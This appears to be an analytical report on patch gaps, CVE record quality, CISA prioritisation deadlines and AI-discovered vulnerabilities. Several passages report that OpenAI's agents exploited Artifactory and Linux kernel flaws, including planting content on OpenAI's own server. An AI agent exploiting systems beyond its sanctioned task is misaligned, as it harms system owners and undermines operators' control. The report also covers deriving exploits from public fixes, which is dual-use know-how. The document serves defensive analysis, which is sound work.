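Google's mean time from patch to exploitation is the most widely quoted figure. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it was 63 days in 2018, and it has since fallen to −7 days. The negative mean reflects how common zero-day attacks are and how long they go on before the maker responds. People often take it as proof that attackers now turn patches into exploits instantly, but an attack that came before the patch can't have been derived from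 it.

A mean is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches and another flaw 115 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days, even though attackers could have learned of nine of the ten flaws from the patches. To measure the patch gap, we would need a separate figure for flaws first exploited after the fix was visible.

#### What VulnCheck's data adds

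VulnCheck comes closer because it publishes the whole distribution. About 23% of the 495 flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record was published, down from about 29% in 2025. Another 15% followed within 31 days. For the remaining 61%, the first known attack came more than a month after publication, and for 30% it came more than a year after. A user who installed every fix within a month would have patched most of these flaws before the first known attack.

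*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of new CVE records had grown by 45% in six months. If AI were already turning every patch into an attack, we would expect the number of exploited flaws to have risen sharply. Garrity cautions that evidence of exploitation often arrives late, so the count for recent flaws will grow. The data also ends in June, before the PaperCut attacks and Google's discovery of the framework. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

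The drop in the median from 120 to 80 days is some evidence that attackers became faster, but the rapid growth in new flaws could also explain it. That growth makes a larger share of all known flaws young, so exploited flaws will tend to be younger too.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the CVE publication date to approximate when defenders learn of a flaw, but a fix can be available earlier. In the cohttp case, the CVE record appeared 15 days after the fix. VulnCheck would have counted an attack on a cohttp server on 24 August as coming before publication, although the fix had been visible for ten days and a release had been available for four. Some of the 23% may therefore be attacks that faster installation would have stopped.

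Rapid7's five-day figure is hard to compare with either of the others, because CISA lists a flaw some time after the first attack and omits many that VulnCheck includes. VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those. If Rapid7 looked only at flaws published in the same year, as its other figures suggest, very slow cases could not appear in its result.

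#### How long installation takes

Less data is available on how quickly people install fixes. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) compiles annual reports from the security-testing company Edgescan and finds that organisations took roughly 48 to 76 days on average to fix high- and critical-severity flaws in their web systems, with little improvement since 2019, though the 2026 value is a projection. Edgescan tests its customers' systems, so it presumably counts from when it finds a flaw there, which can be long after a patch came out. The data cover mistakes in customers' own code as well as outdated software, and averages like this usually leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Organisations that pay for testing are probably also more careful than most.

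Even with those doubts, the number is much larger than the six days the cohttp maintainers could have saved. For a typical organisation, releasing the fix sooner would shorten the patch gap by perhaps a tenth. A faster release matters most to users who install updates automatically, because the wait for a release is nearly their whole gap.

### The maintainer's choices

A maintainer has a good deal of control over what attackers can learn before an update is available, even though they can't make hospitals and banks install it faster.

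#### Fix in private and release at once

Writing and testing the fix in private, then publishing the change and the finished release together, seems safest. F5, the company behind the web server nginx, did this in March 2026 with a flaw found by people working with Claude. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) dates the report to 10 March and the release to 24 March. A public project that watches for unannounced security fixes flagged the change the same day, but this revealed very little because F5 had already published an advisory and a version that users could install.

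Fixing a flaw in private doesn't make the work faster. Wiz's timeline for the PHP flaws, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows a report on 24 August, an acknowledgement from PHP on 21 September and a release on 21 October. Nearly half of the 58 days passed before PHP acknowledged the report. Attackers couldn't learn from a public fix during that time, but they could still have found the flaws themselves, and exploit code was circulating on the day of the release.

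Handling reports in private also takes up people's time. Jeremy Stanley, the coordinator whose question started the April debate on embargoes, wrote in a message archived by Openwall (2026) that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidental leaks before the fixes were ready or the distributors had enough warning. Working in public let a wider group of developers help. A project can manage a private process for two flaws a year, but at two a week it may have to reserve that process for the most serious ones.

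#### Publish the change and release within hours

A maintainer can instead make the fix public and release it almost immediately, without a separate private process. The fix is then visible only briefly before its release, but the maintainer has little time to test it.

A hurried fix may be incomplete. When Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim quickly realised that the existing fixes were insufficient. An incomplete fix is arguably worse than a slow one, because it shows attackers where to look and users who install it wrongly believe they are safe.

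The fix may also break programs that worked before. OCaml's *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* lists several changes to how the library handles web addresses, any of which could break a program that relied on the old behaviour. The maintainers left one new protection off by default because existing programs might not work with it on, so some developers have to read the release notes and change their own code to be fully protected. With less time, the maintainers might not have noticed this compatibility problem.

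Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, points out that large organisations test updates before installing them because they can't risk an update that breaks their systems. Each bad release gives them another reason to test for longer, which lengthens the patch gap for every later fix. Schneier hopes AI will help by writing more reliable patches and testing them on a copy of the customer's systems.

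#### Release continuously

Some software makers publish small updates frequently, so that a security fix never waits long for the next release. Madhavapeddy gives Google's frequent Chrome updates as an example of getting fixes to users quickly. Frequent updates work well for a browser that updates itself, but an organisation that tests every update by hand would get more than it could test and might skip some.

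Instant updates are also risky because an attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version, and users who update immediately will install it. LWN reported a proposal to hold new packages for a few days so that people could examine them. The delay would make stolen logins less useful to attackers, but it would also hold back security fixes unless someone could release them early.

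#### Hide the purpose of the change

Developers can publish a fix without mentioning security. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, wrote in the April debate on embargoes that he increasingly treats flaws found with language models as already public. He removes unneeded details from his change descriptions, then merges the changes and issues releases.

Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian objected about two weeks later that this hides security fixes from other people too. Distributors often maintain older versions of a program and copy only the important changes into them. If they can't tell which changes matter for security, they may miss one, leaving their users vulnerable while attackers with good models work out what the change was for.

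Publishing a fix can quickly reveal the flaw, as happened with Kim's patch. Following the usual practice for Linux networking code, Kim published the fix quietly and explained its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. According to Kaufman, somebody else noticed the change, understood it and announced it, which ended the embargo. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim did. A vague description might still hide a flaw for a few hours while a release is being prepared, but it is a poor way to protect users for weeks.

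#### Publish a mitigation first

When no release is ready, a maintainer or finder can still tell users how to protect themselves. Calif did this in June 2026 for a flaw that affected several web servers. Calif, quoted in *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* (Coopersmith, 2026), said it had used the public fixes for some of the servers to find the same flaw in Microsoft's IIS and two others. It reasoned that anyone with a capable model could do the same, so it notified the other makers and published its advice without waiting for them.

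The message archived by Openwall told nginx users to upgrade. Apache's fix was in the public source code and in a separately released component, but not yet in the main series that most people install. Apache users who couldn't upgrade therefore had to turn off HTTP/2, a newer and usually faster way of delivering web pages. The longer copy at The Mail Archive also describes a smaller settings change that reduces the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

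Some flaws have no mitigation, and where one exists, users who apply it lose a feature. Publishing a mitigation also tells attackers roughly where to look, which Madhavapeddy's experiment suggests may be enough for them to find the flaw. Publishing one is a bad idea if nobody outside the project knows of the flaw and a release is two days away, but it makes sense if a fix is already visible or an agent has already used the flaw, because attackers then have better information than the mitigation would give them.

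For most serious flaws, the best of these choices seems to be for a small group to write the fix privately and publish it together with the release. Maintainers can also make users less afraid to install updates. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes curl's policy of keeping its interfaces stable so that users can always move to the newest version. This limits how much the developers can redesign curl, but a company whose software has never been broken by a curl update has less reason to spend six weeks testing the next one.

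## Writing the CVE record

Many organisations learn that their version of a product needs a fix through CVE records, which their patching tools import automatically. A CNA must supply a description, the affected products and at least one reference. It may also add credits, the source of the discovery and a timeline. CISA puts its SSVC values in a separate part of the record, so it can add to what the CNA wrote but can't rewrite it.

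CVE-2026-65921, a flaw in Artifactory, is a fairly typical case. JFrog reserved the number on 23 July 2026 and published the record on 27 July, the day it announced that OpenAI's models had exploited flaws in Artifactory. it-daily's *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* notes that neither JFrog nor OpenAI had confirmed whether the flaws published that day were the ones the models used. It is still unclear whether they used CVE-2026-65921.

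### What JFrog and CISA recorded

#### Description and affected versions

In *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), JFrog describes in one sentence a flaw that could let someone write files outside the intended location. JFrog rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, and the severity data shows that the attacker needs an account. Administrators can't tell from the description or the severity data whether the attack depends on a particular feature or setting. JFrog could have stated this without explaining the method.

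Linux's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), the record for the kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July, is much more detailed. It explains the faulty code, the earlier changes that caused the problem and the reason for each part of the severity score. The kernel's developers revealed little by publishing this, because anyone could already read the fix.

The affected versions are probably the most useful part of a record. JFrog lists corrected versions of Artifactory in six release series, the newest being 7.161.15. But Lutra Security's *Authenticated users may write data outside the intended Docker cache path* (2026), a copy of the record for CVE-2026-66384, lists the corrected version for that flaw as 7.161.16. A customer who had promptly installed 7.161.15 was therefore still exposed to the flaw, which agents had used since 9 July. Its record came out on 12 August, 16 days after the others.

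#### Credits and discovery source

The CVE format has ten types of credit. A CNA can credit finders, reporters, coordinators, sponsors, analysts who check the finding, and the people who write, review and test the fix. An "other" type covers anyone else who helped, and a "tool" type covers software used in the discovery, so a CNA can already name an AI model.

JFrog credits Matthew Bryant of OpenAI as the finder of CVE-2026-65921 and names no tool. *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026) and *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026) credit two other OpenAI employees in the same way. But JFrog wrote in its announcement, which Security Affairs quotes, that "OpenAI's models identified" the zero-days. Bryant might have found this one unaided, asked a model to look for it, or recognised it in the agents'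 logs. In the last case, "reporter" or "analyst" would describe Bryant's role better than "finder".

The credit for CVE-2026-66384 is harder to defend. JFrog names Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI as the finder, but OpenAI says an agent was exploiting the flaw on 9 July, when it was still unknown. Researchers who relied on the credits would count this AI discovery as a human one.

Readers can still use credits to correct other accounts. Security Affairs reported that JFrog had credited OpenAI's models with nine flaws, while Willison counted eight. JFrog's *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026), published the same day, credits Uri Katz of Oligo Security, which very likely explains the difference.

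In all four of these July records, JFrog lists the discovery source as "UNKNOWN". This can't be right, because JFrog also names an outside finder in each. Most likely, nobody changed the form's default value.

#### References and timeline

Both references for CVE-2026-65921 lead to JFrog's own pages, including release notes in which JFrog didn't mention exploitation. The Dutch NCSC's advisory of 31 July, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), also links to OpenAI's statement about the incident. JFrog could have linked to that statement too and added a sentence explaining whether it concerned this flaw.

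JFrog supplied no timeline, so readers have only the dates of reservation and publication, which are a poor guide to the length of the embargo. JFrog reserved three of the July numbers, including the one for Oligo's flaw, in the same millisecond, so it was evidently reserving them in a block. If OpenAI reported CVE-2026-65921 on 6 July, along with the flaw its agents had used in June, the embargo lasted 21 days, but measuring from reservation would give four. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing also measured from reservation to publication, so its figures have the same weakness.

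#### CISA's values

CISA added its assessment 49 minutes after JFrog published the record. It listed exploitation as "none", automation as "no" and technical impact as "total". It assessed the other three July flaws within 12 to 45 minutes and also listed their exploitation as "none". CISA had enough time to read a short record, but hardly enough to investigate an incident at another company.

Under SSVC, "none" means there is no evidence of exploitation and no public proof of concept. Many readers will take it to mean that nobody has exploited the flaw, which CISA couldn't have known that evening. "Unknown" would have been more accurate, but the scheme's only other values are "proof of concept" and "active".

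### Later corrections

| | CVE-2026-65921 | CVE-2026-66384 | CVE-2026-53362 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Artifactory | Artifactory | Linux kernel |
| Number reserved | 23 July | 25 July | 9 June |
| Record published | 27 July | 12 August | 4 July |
| Credited finder | Matthew Bryant, OpenAI | Kostya Kortchinsky, OpenAI | None |
| First known use by OpenAI's agents | Not established | 9 July | 19 July |
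| CISA's value for exploitation | "None", unchanged in late November | "None" on 2 September | "None", then "active" from 28 August |

CISA corrected the kernel record's exploitation status from "none" to "active", according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026). CISA's entry dates the new value to 28 August, one day after the KEV listing. In October, Siemens added an industrial controller module to the affected products. The credits are still missing, although Lee (2026), in *CVE-2026-53362, CVE-2026-53366*, had announced the flaw on a public mailing list on 20 July and copied in two other people, who may have helped to find it.

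The correction to CVE-2026-66384 came more slowly, if it came at all. On 2 September, six days after the KEV listing, the security company SOCRadar showed exploitation as both "Confirmed", from CISA's catalog, and "None", from CISA's SSVC values. CISA may already have changed the SSVC value by then, since third-party copies can be out of date. SOCRadar also reported a public proof of concept, which, if genuine, would have made "None" wrong even if the agents had not exploited the bug.

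stack.watch's *Path Traversal in JFrog Artifactory Archive Extraction* (2026) still showed "none" for CVE-2026-65921 in late November. That entry needed no correction if the agents never used this flaw.

Readers fill in missing context, sometimes incorrectly. stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) describes CVE-2026-66384 as "actively exploited by threat actors". Security Arsenal, a security company, drew the same conclusion from the KEV listing. Kovacs, writing that week, correctly attributed the known exploitation to OpenAI's agents.

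Even a detailed record doesn't prevent such errors. The record for the kernel flaw contained the correct version numbers, but OpenCVE's entry adds AI-generated advice to upgrade to a version that contains a certain code change. That change made the flaw exploitable, according to the kernel developers' description, which OpenCVE reproduces on the same page. An administrator who followed the advice literally could install a vulnerable kernel.

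### What a full entry would contain

A fuller record for CVE-2026-65921 would need only a few more sentences. Some depend on facts that only JFrog and OpenAI have, so the draft below leaves those details open.

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A user with an Artifactory account can write files outside the intended location. JFrog to add: which settings make this possible. |
| Affected versions | Self-hosted Artifactory before 7.111.18, 7.117.25, 7.125.18, 7.133.27, 7.146.34 or 7.161.15, depending on the release series. JFrog has already fixed its cloud service. |
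| Credits | Matthew Bryant of OpenAI reported the flaw. OpenAI to confirm: whether Bryant or a model found it, and which model. |
| Discovery source | External. |
| Exploitation | JFrog and OpenAI to state: whether OpenAI's agents used this flaw, on whose systems and when. Other exploitation: none known to JFrog on 27 July 2026. |
| Timeline | Date of OpenAI's report: JFrog to add. Fix and record published: 27 July 2026. |
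| References | JFrog's advisory and release notes, and OpenAI's account if the agents used the flaw. |

None of this would teach an attacker how to exploit the flaw. JFrog presumably knew the report date on 27 July, and OpenAI could have checked its logs for the rest. If OpenAI hadn't finished checking, "under investigation" would have been acceptable, as long as somebody updated the record afterwards.

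The entry for CVE-2026-66384 could be more complete, because OpenAI has published when and where its agents used the flaw. OpenAI also found no evidence that any other workload ran the content the agent had planted, a finding that would help a defender judge the extent of the damage.

### When the maker writes its own record

JFrog is the CNA for its own products, so it decides how to describe and score its own mistakes. This is practical because nobody knows the affected versions better. But a vendor also has commercial reasons to keep the description short, choose mild words and leave out an embarrassing incident.

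The published record of Oligo's flaw has an inconsistency of this kind. JFrog's description limits the harm to "integrity and availability impact at a low level", but its severity data rates the impact on integrity as high, and the overall score is 7.1. This may be a slip, but it makes the flaw sound less serious to people who read only the description.

JFrog's own records aren't consistent, either. *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), its record for the flaw that outsiders attacked in late August, has no credits and no discovery source. CISA later added "active" and a timeline entry for the KEV listing, but it couldn't supply the missing finder's name.

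AI companies have the same conflict over flaws in their own products, and at least one seems to have become a CNA. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) lists "OAI" as the assigner for a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI published that record in June 2026, about five minutes after reserving the number. The corrected version is 1.2025.288.15, and if "2025.288" means the 288th day of 2025, the fix came more than seven months before the record.

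Letting OpenAI write the Artifactory records would only have replaced one interested party with another. OpenAI knows what its agents did, but it has an interest in making them look harmless. It would be better for the product's maker to write about the product and link to a signed, dated statement from the operator about the agent.

### Whether to record that AI found the flaw

The CVE Program accepts records without any credits, as it did for the kernel flaw, so it doesn't require CNAs to disclose an AI finder. Disclosure would help researchers, though. Mosk had to estimate the effect of Claude Mythos indirectly because CVE records don't show which flaws the model found. Reliable credits would have allowed a direct count. They would also show which kinds of flaw models find most often, and so where makers should look next.

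The CVE record also matters for accountability. If an AI company's agents find and exploit a flaw, the permanent record shouldn't show the company only as the employer of a helpful researcher. A reader who sees "Kostya Kortchinsky | OpenAI" couldn't tell from that credit that an agent had attacked OpenAI's own server.

The main objection to the label is that nobody can check it. A CNA sees an email and perhaps a reproducer, which look much the same whoever found the bug. AI companies may claim too much because they gain publicity when their models get credit. Individual reporters may hide their use of AI, as some did at curl, and the Linux kernel's rule gives them a reason to. A count based on these labels would therefore partly measure reporters' incentives to be honest. A yes-or-no label also wouldn't distinguish a model that searched for three days from one that only corrected the reporter's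 English.

Who or what found a bug affects the risk while an embargo lasts, even though the same bug needs the same patch. Once the CVE record is published, the finder matters little to risk because everyone can read about the flaw.

It seems best to make AI credit optional but specific. If the reporter supplies it, the CNA could name the model under "tool" and the person who checked the finding under "analyst". A blank field would mean only that nobody had made a claim. Researchers would get incomplete data, but that is better than a compulsory label that people have reasons to falsify.

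The case for disclosing whether an agent exploited the flaw is much stronger than the case for disclosing whether an agent found it. Exploitation bears directly on risk, and the operator often has logs that can support or disprove a claim that it happened. The incidents at OpenAI have led to confusion partly because the CVE records contain neither fact.

### More records and less checking

In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast about 59,000 new CVE records for the year, with a 90% range of roughly 30,000 to 118,000. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by November, equal to about 9% of the central estimate, though many were duplicates or ordinary bugs that won't get a CVE number.

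The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, adds its own severity scores and product data to CVE records. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST acknowledged in April 2026 that the database could no longer keep pace. NIST is now moving to risk-based triage, which gives priority to the most dangerous flaws.

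This makes the CNA's work more important. When NVD analysts examined most records, they could catch a missing version or a doubtful score. Now a record for a medium-severity flaw, such as CVE-2026-66384, may reach defenders exactly as the vendor wrote it.

### Rapid7's proposed fields

Rapid7 wants to change what CVE records contain. It has a commercial interest in richer records, because they would make the products it sells to help companies find and rank vulnerabilities more useful. It presented its proposals at a White House consultation in June, before the Artifactory incident became public.

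One proposal is to add a field for exploitability that an AI has demonstrated and somebody has verified. This would fill a gap in SSVC, which has no option for recording a working exploit that only a laboratory holds. With such a field, JFrog could have warned customers about CVE-2026-66384 when it published the record on 12 August, 15 days before the KEV listing. It is hard to decide who should verify the exploits. Rapid7 calls for independent verification of AI companies' claims in general, but checking every exploit would need skilled people, whose work is already the slowest part of reporting.

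Rapid7 also proposes including information on *chaining*, which means combining several flaws in one attack. Severity scores cover each flaw separately, so they can be too low for a minor flaw that lets an attacker reach a serious one. But even nine flaws can form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and an attacker can also combine them with flaws in other companies' products, so a CNA can't assess every combination. It could reasonably list only the chains that somebody has demonstrated.

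The third idea, *reachability* guidance, would probably help defenders most. It describes the conditions under which an attacker can reach the vulnerable code. JFrog's description of CVE-2026-66384 mentions only "specific remote-repository conditions", so customers can't tell whether their installations meet them. A CNA doesn't know how each customer has configured the software, but it can name the setting to check.

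Rapid7 would require this guidance alongside AI-discovered findings. Administrators need the same information when a person finds the flaw, so it seems hard to justify limiting the requirement to AI. The limit would also give reporters another reason to conceal how they found a bug. Asking every CNA for one sentence on the necessary conditions would avoid this and add less work than either of the other two fields.

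## Deciding which AI-found bugs to patch first

Most organisations now receive more CVE records than they can act on. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 2,500 new high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in July 2026, roughly five times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. A high severity rating therefore narrows the list much less than it used to. Rapid7 (2026) reports that new high- and critical-severity flaws doubled from 4,268 in the second quarter of 2025 to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at around 40.

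AI finds many of the new flaws, but the evidence so far doesn't support moving a flaw up or down the patch list for that reason. Capable models find dangerous bugs, and models also report many trivial ones. Once a flaw is public, defenders can look up most of what determines its risk, and knowing who found it adds little.

### How often attackers exploit AI-found flaws

For VulnCheck's July 2026 report, Patrick Garrity combined a personal record of flaws credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of flaws discovered with AI. Of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, 14 (1.3%) were also in VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws, which is broader than CISA's. VulnCheck had seen attackers use four of those 14 against its decoy servers.

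VulnCheck's figure for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was almost the same, at 1.4 per 100 new CVE records, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. Garrity saw no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited. Project Glasswing's results looked similar. Garrity traced 126 published CVE records to the project's findings, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws.

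This reading is reasonable, but the comparison is rough. With only 14 exploited flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1.4% is not the exploitation rate of *new* flaws, because VulnCheck counts every flaw first known to be exploited in those six months, including some from many years ago. Makers and other CVE Numbering Authorities published roughly 35,000 CVE records in that half-year, and attackers used about 200 of those flaws (about 0.6%) within 31 days of publication. Most AI-found flaws are probably recent too, so attackers may have exploited them more often than other flaws of the same age. VulnCheck doesn't break the 1,061 flaws down by age, so it is hard to say how much more often, if at all.

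### What kinds of flaws AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group looked at a longer period, from January 2025 to August 2026, and examined what an attacker could do with each flaw. CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery, so Google could only class flaws as "likely" AI-discovered. Half of the flaws in that class allowed *remote code execution*, which lets an attacker run commands on a machine over a network, compared with 26% of other flaws.

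Google also rated each flaw's risk on its own scale, which differs from the usual severity scores. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for the ratings above medium, so AI-found flaws were no more likely than the others to be rated above medium.

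The highest ratings matter most here, because attackers favour those flaws. Google rated 75 of the 141 flaws it saw attackers exploit in the first eight months of 2026 as high risk, compared with 28 of 127 in all of 2025. The title of Markovic's article overstates the figures. AI-found flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, but no more likely to be in the small group that attackers use most.

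Google's figures show disclosure and exploitation both rising. Monthly CVE disclosures went from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, with 22 in August alone, and account for about 40% of the increase. By subtraction, exploited known flaws rose from between two and three a month to about seven. Google says it is possible that attackers are using AI to turn published fixes into attacks.

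Exploitation remains rare. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's rate for AI-found flaws is 1.3%, but VulnCheck collects reports of exploitation from many more sources, so its rates are higher for every kind of flaw. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI-found flaws are six times as dangerous.

Google's best example of attackers exploiting an AI-found flaw is CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust software that support staff use to control other people's computers. An agent from Hacktron AI found it. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners. Attackers would very likely have moved just as fast if a person had found the flaw,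 because exploiting it required no account and the product gives access to many other machines. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

### Why both results can be right

VulnCheck measured actual exploitation, while Google measured what exploiting a flaw would let an attacker do. AI-found flaws can be more powerful on average without having a visibly higher exploitation rate. Suppose attackers exploit 2% of flaws that allow remote code execution and 0.5% of all others. With Google's proportions, they would exploit 1.25% of AI-found flaws and about 0.9% of the rest. In a sample of 1,061 flaws, that is about 13 exploited flaws instead of nine, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

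Both results also depend on what people ask their models to search. Google believes its figures largely reflect this, because research programmes point their agents at critical infrastructure and at the boundaries that stop users from gaining extra privileges. A human team given the same targets might find equally serious flaws. The choice of targets probably raises VulnCheck's exploitation rate too. Its 14 exploited flaws include some in Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's software, which attackers would study even if no model had searched them.

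Missing credits distort the comparison in more than one direction. When a CVE record names only a person, as JFrog's did for the Artifactory flaws, an AI discovery is counted as a human one, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. AI companies have good reason to publicise their most serious discoveries, which makes the credited flaws look worse than AI-found flaws in general. Cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws are in neither group. Attackers claim no credit, so researchers can seldom count the flaws their agents find as AI discoveries, even though those flaws are exploited from the start. The MONAI Label flaw is an exception only because Amazon found the attacker's server.

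The largest problem with VulnCheck's figure is probably that it was published too soon. Glasswing began in April, and VulnCheck published the figure in July. For most exploited flaws, the first known attack comes more than a month after the flaw is published. More of the 1,061 flaws will turn out to have been exploited, even if attackers get no faster.

A better study would compare AI-found flaws with other flaws published in the same month for the same products, and follow both groups for at least a year. Until someone does this, defenders can conclude little more from the exploitation data than that no large difference has been detected.

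### The four questions in CISA's directive

US federal agencies don't have to consider who found a flaw. CISA's directive BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines based on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total or only partial control?

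CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE number. Only the agency running the machine can answer the question about exposure, because the answer depends on how the machine is set up. Under the earlier directive, BOD 22-01, deadlines depended mainly on whether a flaw was in the catalog, so an internal test server got the same deadline as a public login page.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. They fit into eight rows:

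| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
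| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |

"Next upgrade" means the agency may wait until it next rebuilds the machine or gives it a major upgrade, which could take years. The deadlines also change with the facts. If CISA adds a flaw to the catalog, an agency that had planned to wait may have 14 days. If the agency disconnects a machine from the internet, it usually gets more time.

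*Forensic triage* means checking whether somebody has already broken in. An update closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder who has already come through it, and installing the update can destroy evidence. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's suggested schedule. Within two hours of a listing, the agency works out which machines need triage. During the first day, staff save what is in the machines' memory, which disappears when the power goes off, and only then install the fix. They look for signs of intruders on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

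Agencies had 180 days from June, until 7 December 2026, to meet the full set of deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. The directive is advisory for everyone else.

#### The two flaws that OpenAI's agents used

CISA listed the Linux kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362 and the Artifactory flaw CVE-2026-66384 on 27 August, after OpenAI reported that its agents had used both. According to Paganini, agencies had until 30 August to address the kernel flaw and 10 September to address the Artifactory one.

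The kernel flaw gives an attacker total control, but only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. This makes a whole attack from outside hard to automate, so the answer to the automation question is probably no. With those answers, a publicly exposed machine gets three days with forensic triage, which matches the 30 August deadline. A machine that outsiders can't reach gets 14 days, until 10 September. CISA's catalog entry gives only the earlier date, but the copy at SOCRadar also tells owners to evaluate each machine's exposure themselves, so the published date seems to be for the worst case.

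Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, wrongly describes three days with triage as the rule for every listed flaw that gives total control, whether or not the machine is exposed. CERT/CC's table makes an exception for flaws that attackers can't exploit automatically on machines that outsiders can't reach. The exception gives an agency with thousands of internal Linux servers 11 more days to patch such flaws.

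SOCRadar reports that CISA rated the Artifactory flaw as not automatable, with partial impact. A listed flaw with those ratings has a 14-day deadline whether or not the machine is exposed, so this one is due by 10 September. The table doesn't require forensic triage for this combination, although the general wording of CISA's catalog entry mentions it.

OpenAI's agents found the Artifactory flaw by themselves, but for the kernel flaw they adapted an exploit from the internet. The kernel flaw still got the earlier deadline, because it gives an attacker more control. Being listed as exploited made both deadlines much shorter. Without a listing, exposed machines would have had a deadline of 14 days for the kernel flaw and 60 for the Artifactory flaw, and internal machines could have waited for their next upgrade.

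#### An AI-found flaw with no known use

OpenAI's models probably also found CVE-2026-65921, an Artifactory flaw from July, though nobody has shown that the agents used it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026) shows that CISA rated the flaw as not automatable, with total impact. Because the flaw isn't listed, an exposed server has a 14-day deadline for patching, and an internal one can wait.

| Flaw | Severity score | In KEV? | Exposed machine | Internal machine |
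|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel: CVE-2026-53362 | 7.8 | Yes | 3 days, with triage | 14 days |
| Artifactory: CVE-2026-66384 | 5.3 | Yes | 14 days | 14 days |
| Artifactory: CVE-2026-65921 | 8.8 | No | 14 days | Next upgrade |

On an internal server, the Artifactory flaw with a score of 5.3 should be patched before the one with 8.8. This order is intended under the directive, because someone has shown that the first flaw works outside a test. If OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used CVE-2026-65921, and CISA listed it, an agency's deadline for patching an exposed server would fall from 14 days to three. JFrog's record doesn't include whether the agents used that flaw. Who found it doesn't affect the deadline.

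In practice, administrators install releases rather than fix flaws one at a time. Artifactory 7.161.16 fixes both flaws in its series, so a company that updates because of the more urgent one also fixes the other.

### Whether three days is realistic

The usual objection to the directive is that organisations take far longer to fix flaws than CISA's shortest deadline of three days. Tenable cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days.

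CISA responds that the shortest deadline seldom applies. When it tried the directive's rules at one large civilian agency, only 1% of *instances* (one flaw on one machine) fell into the three-day category, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The 43-day figure also comes from a time when organisations were trying to fix far more flaws urgently. An agency that can put off more than half of its fixes should be able to make the rest faster.

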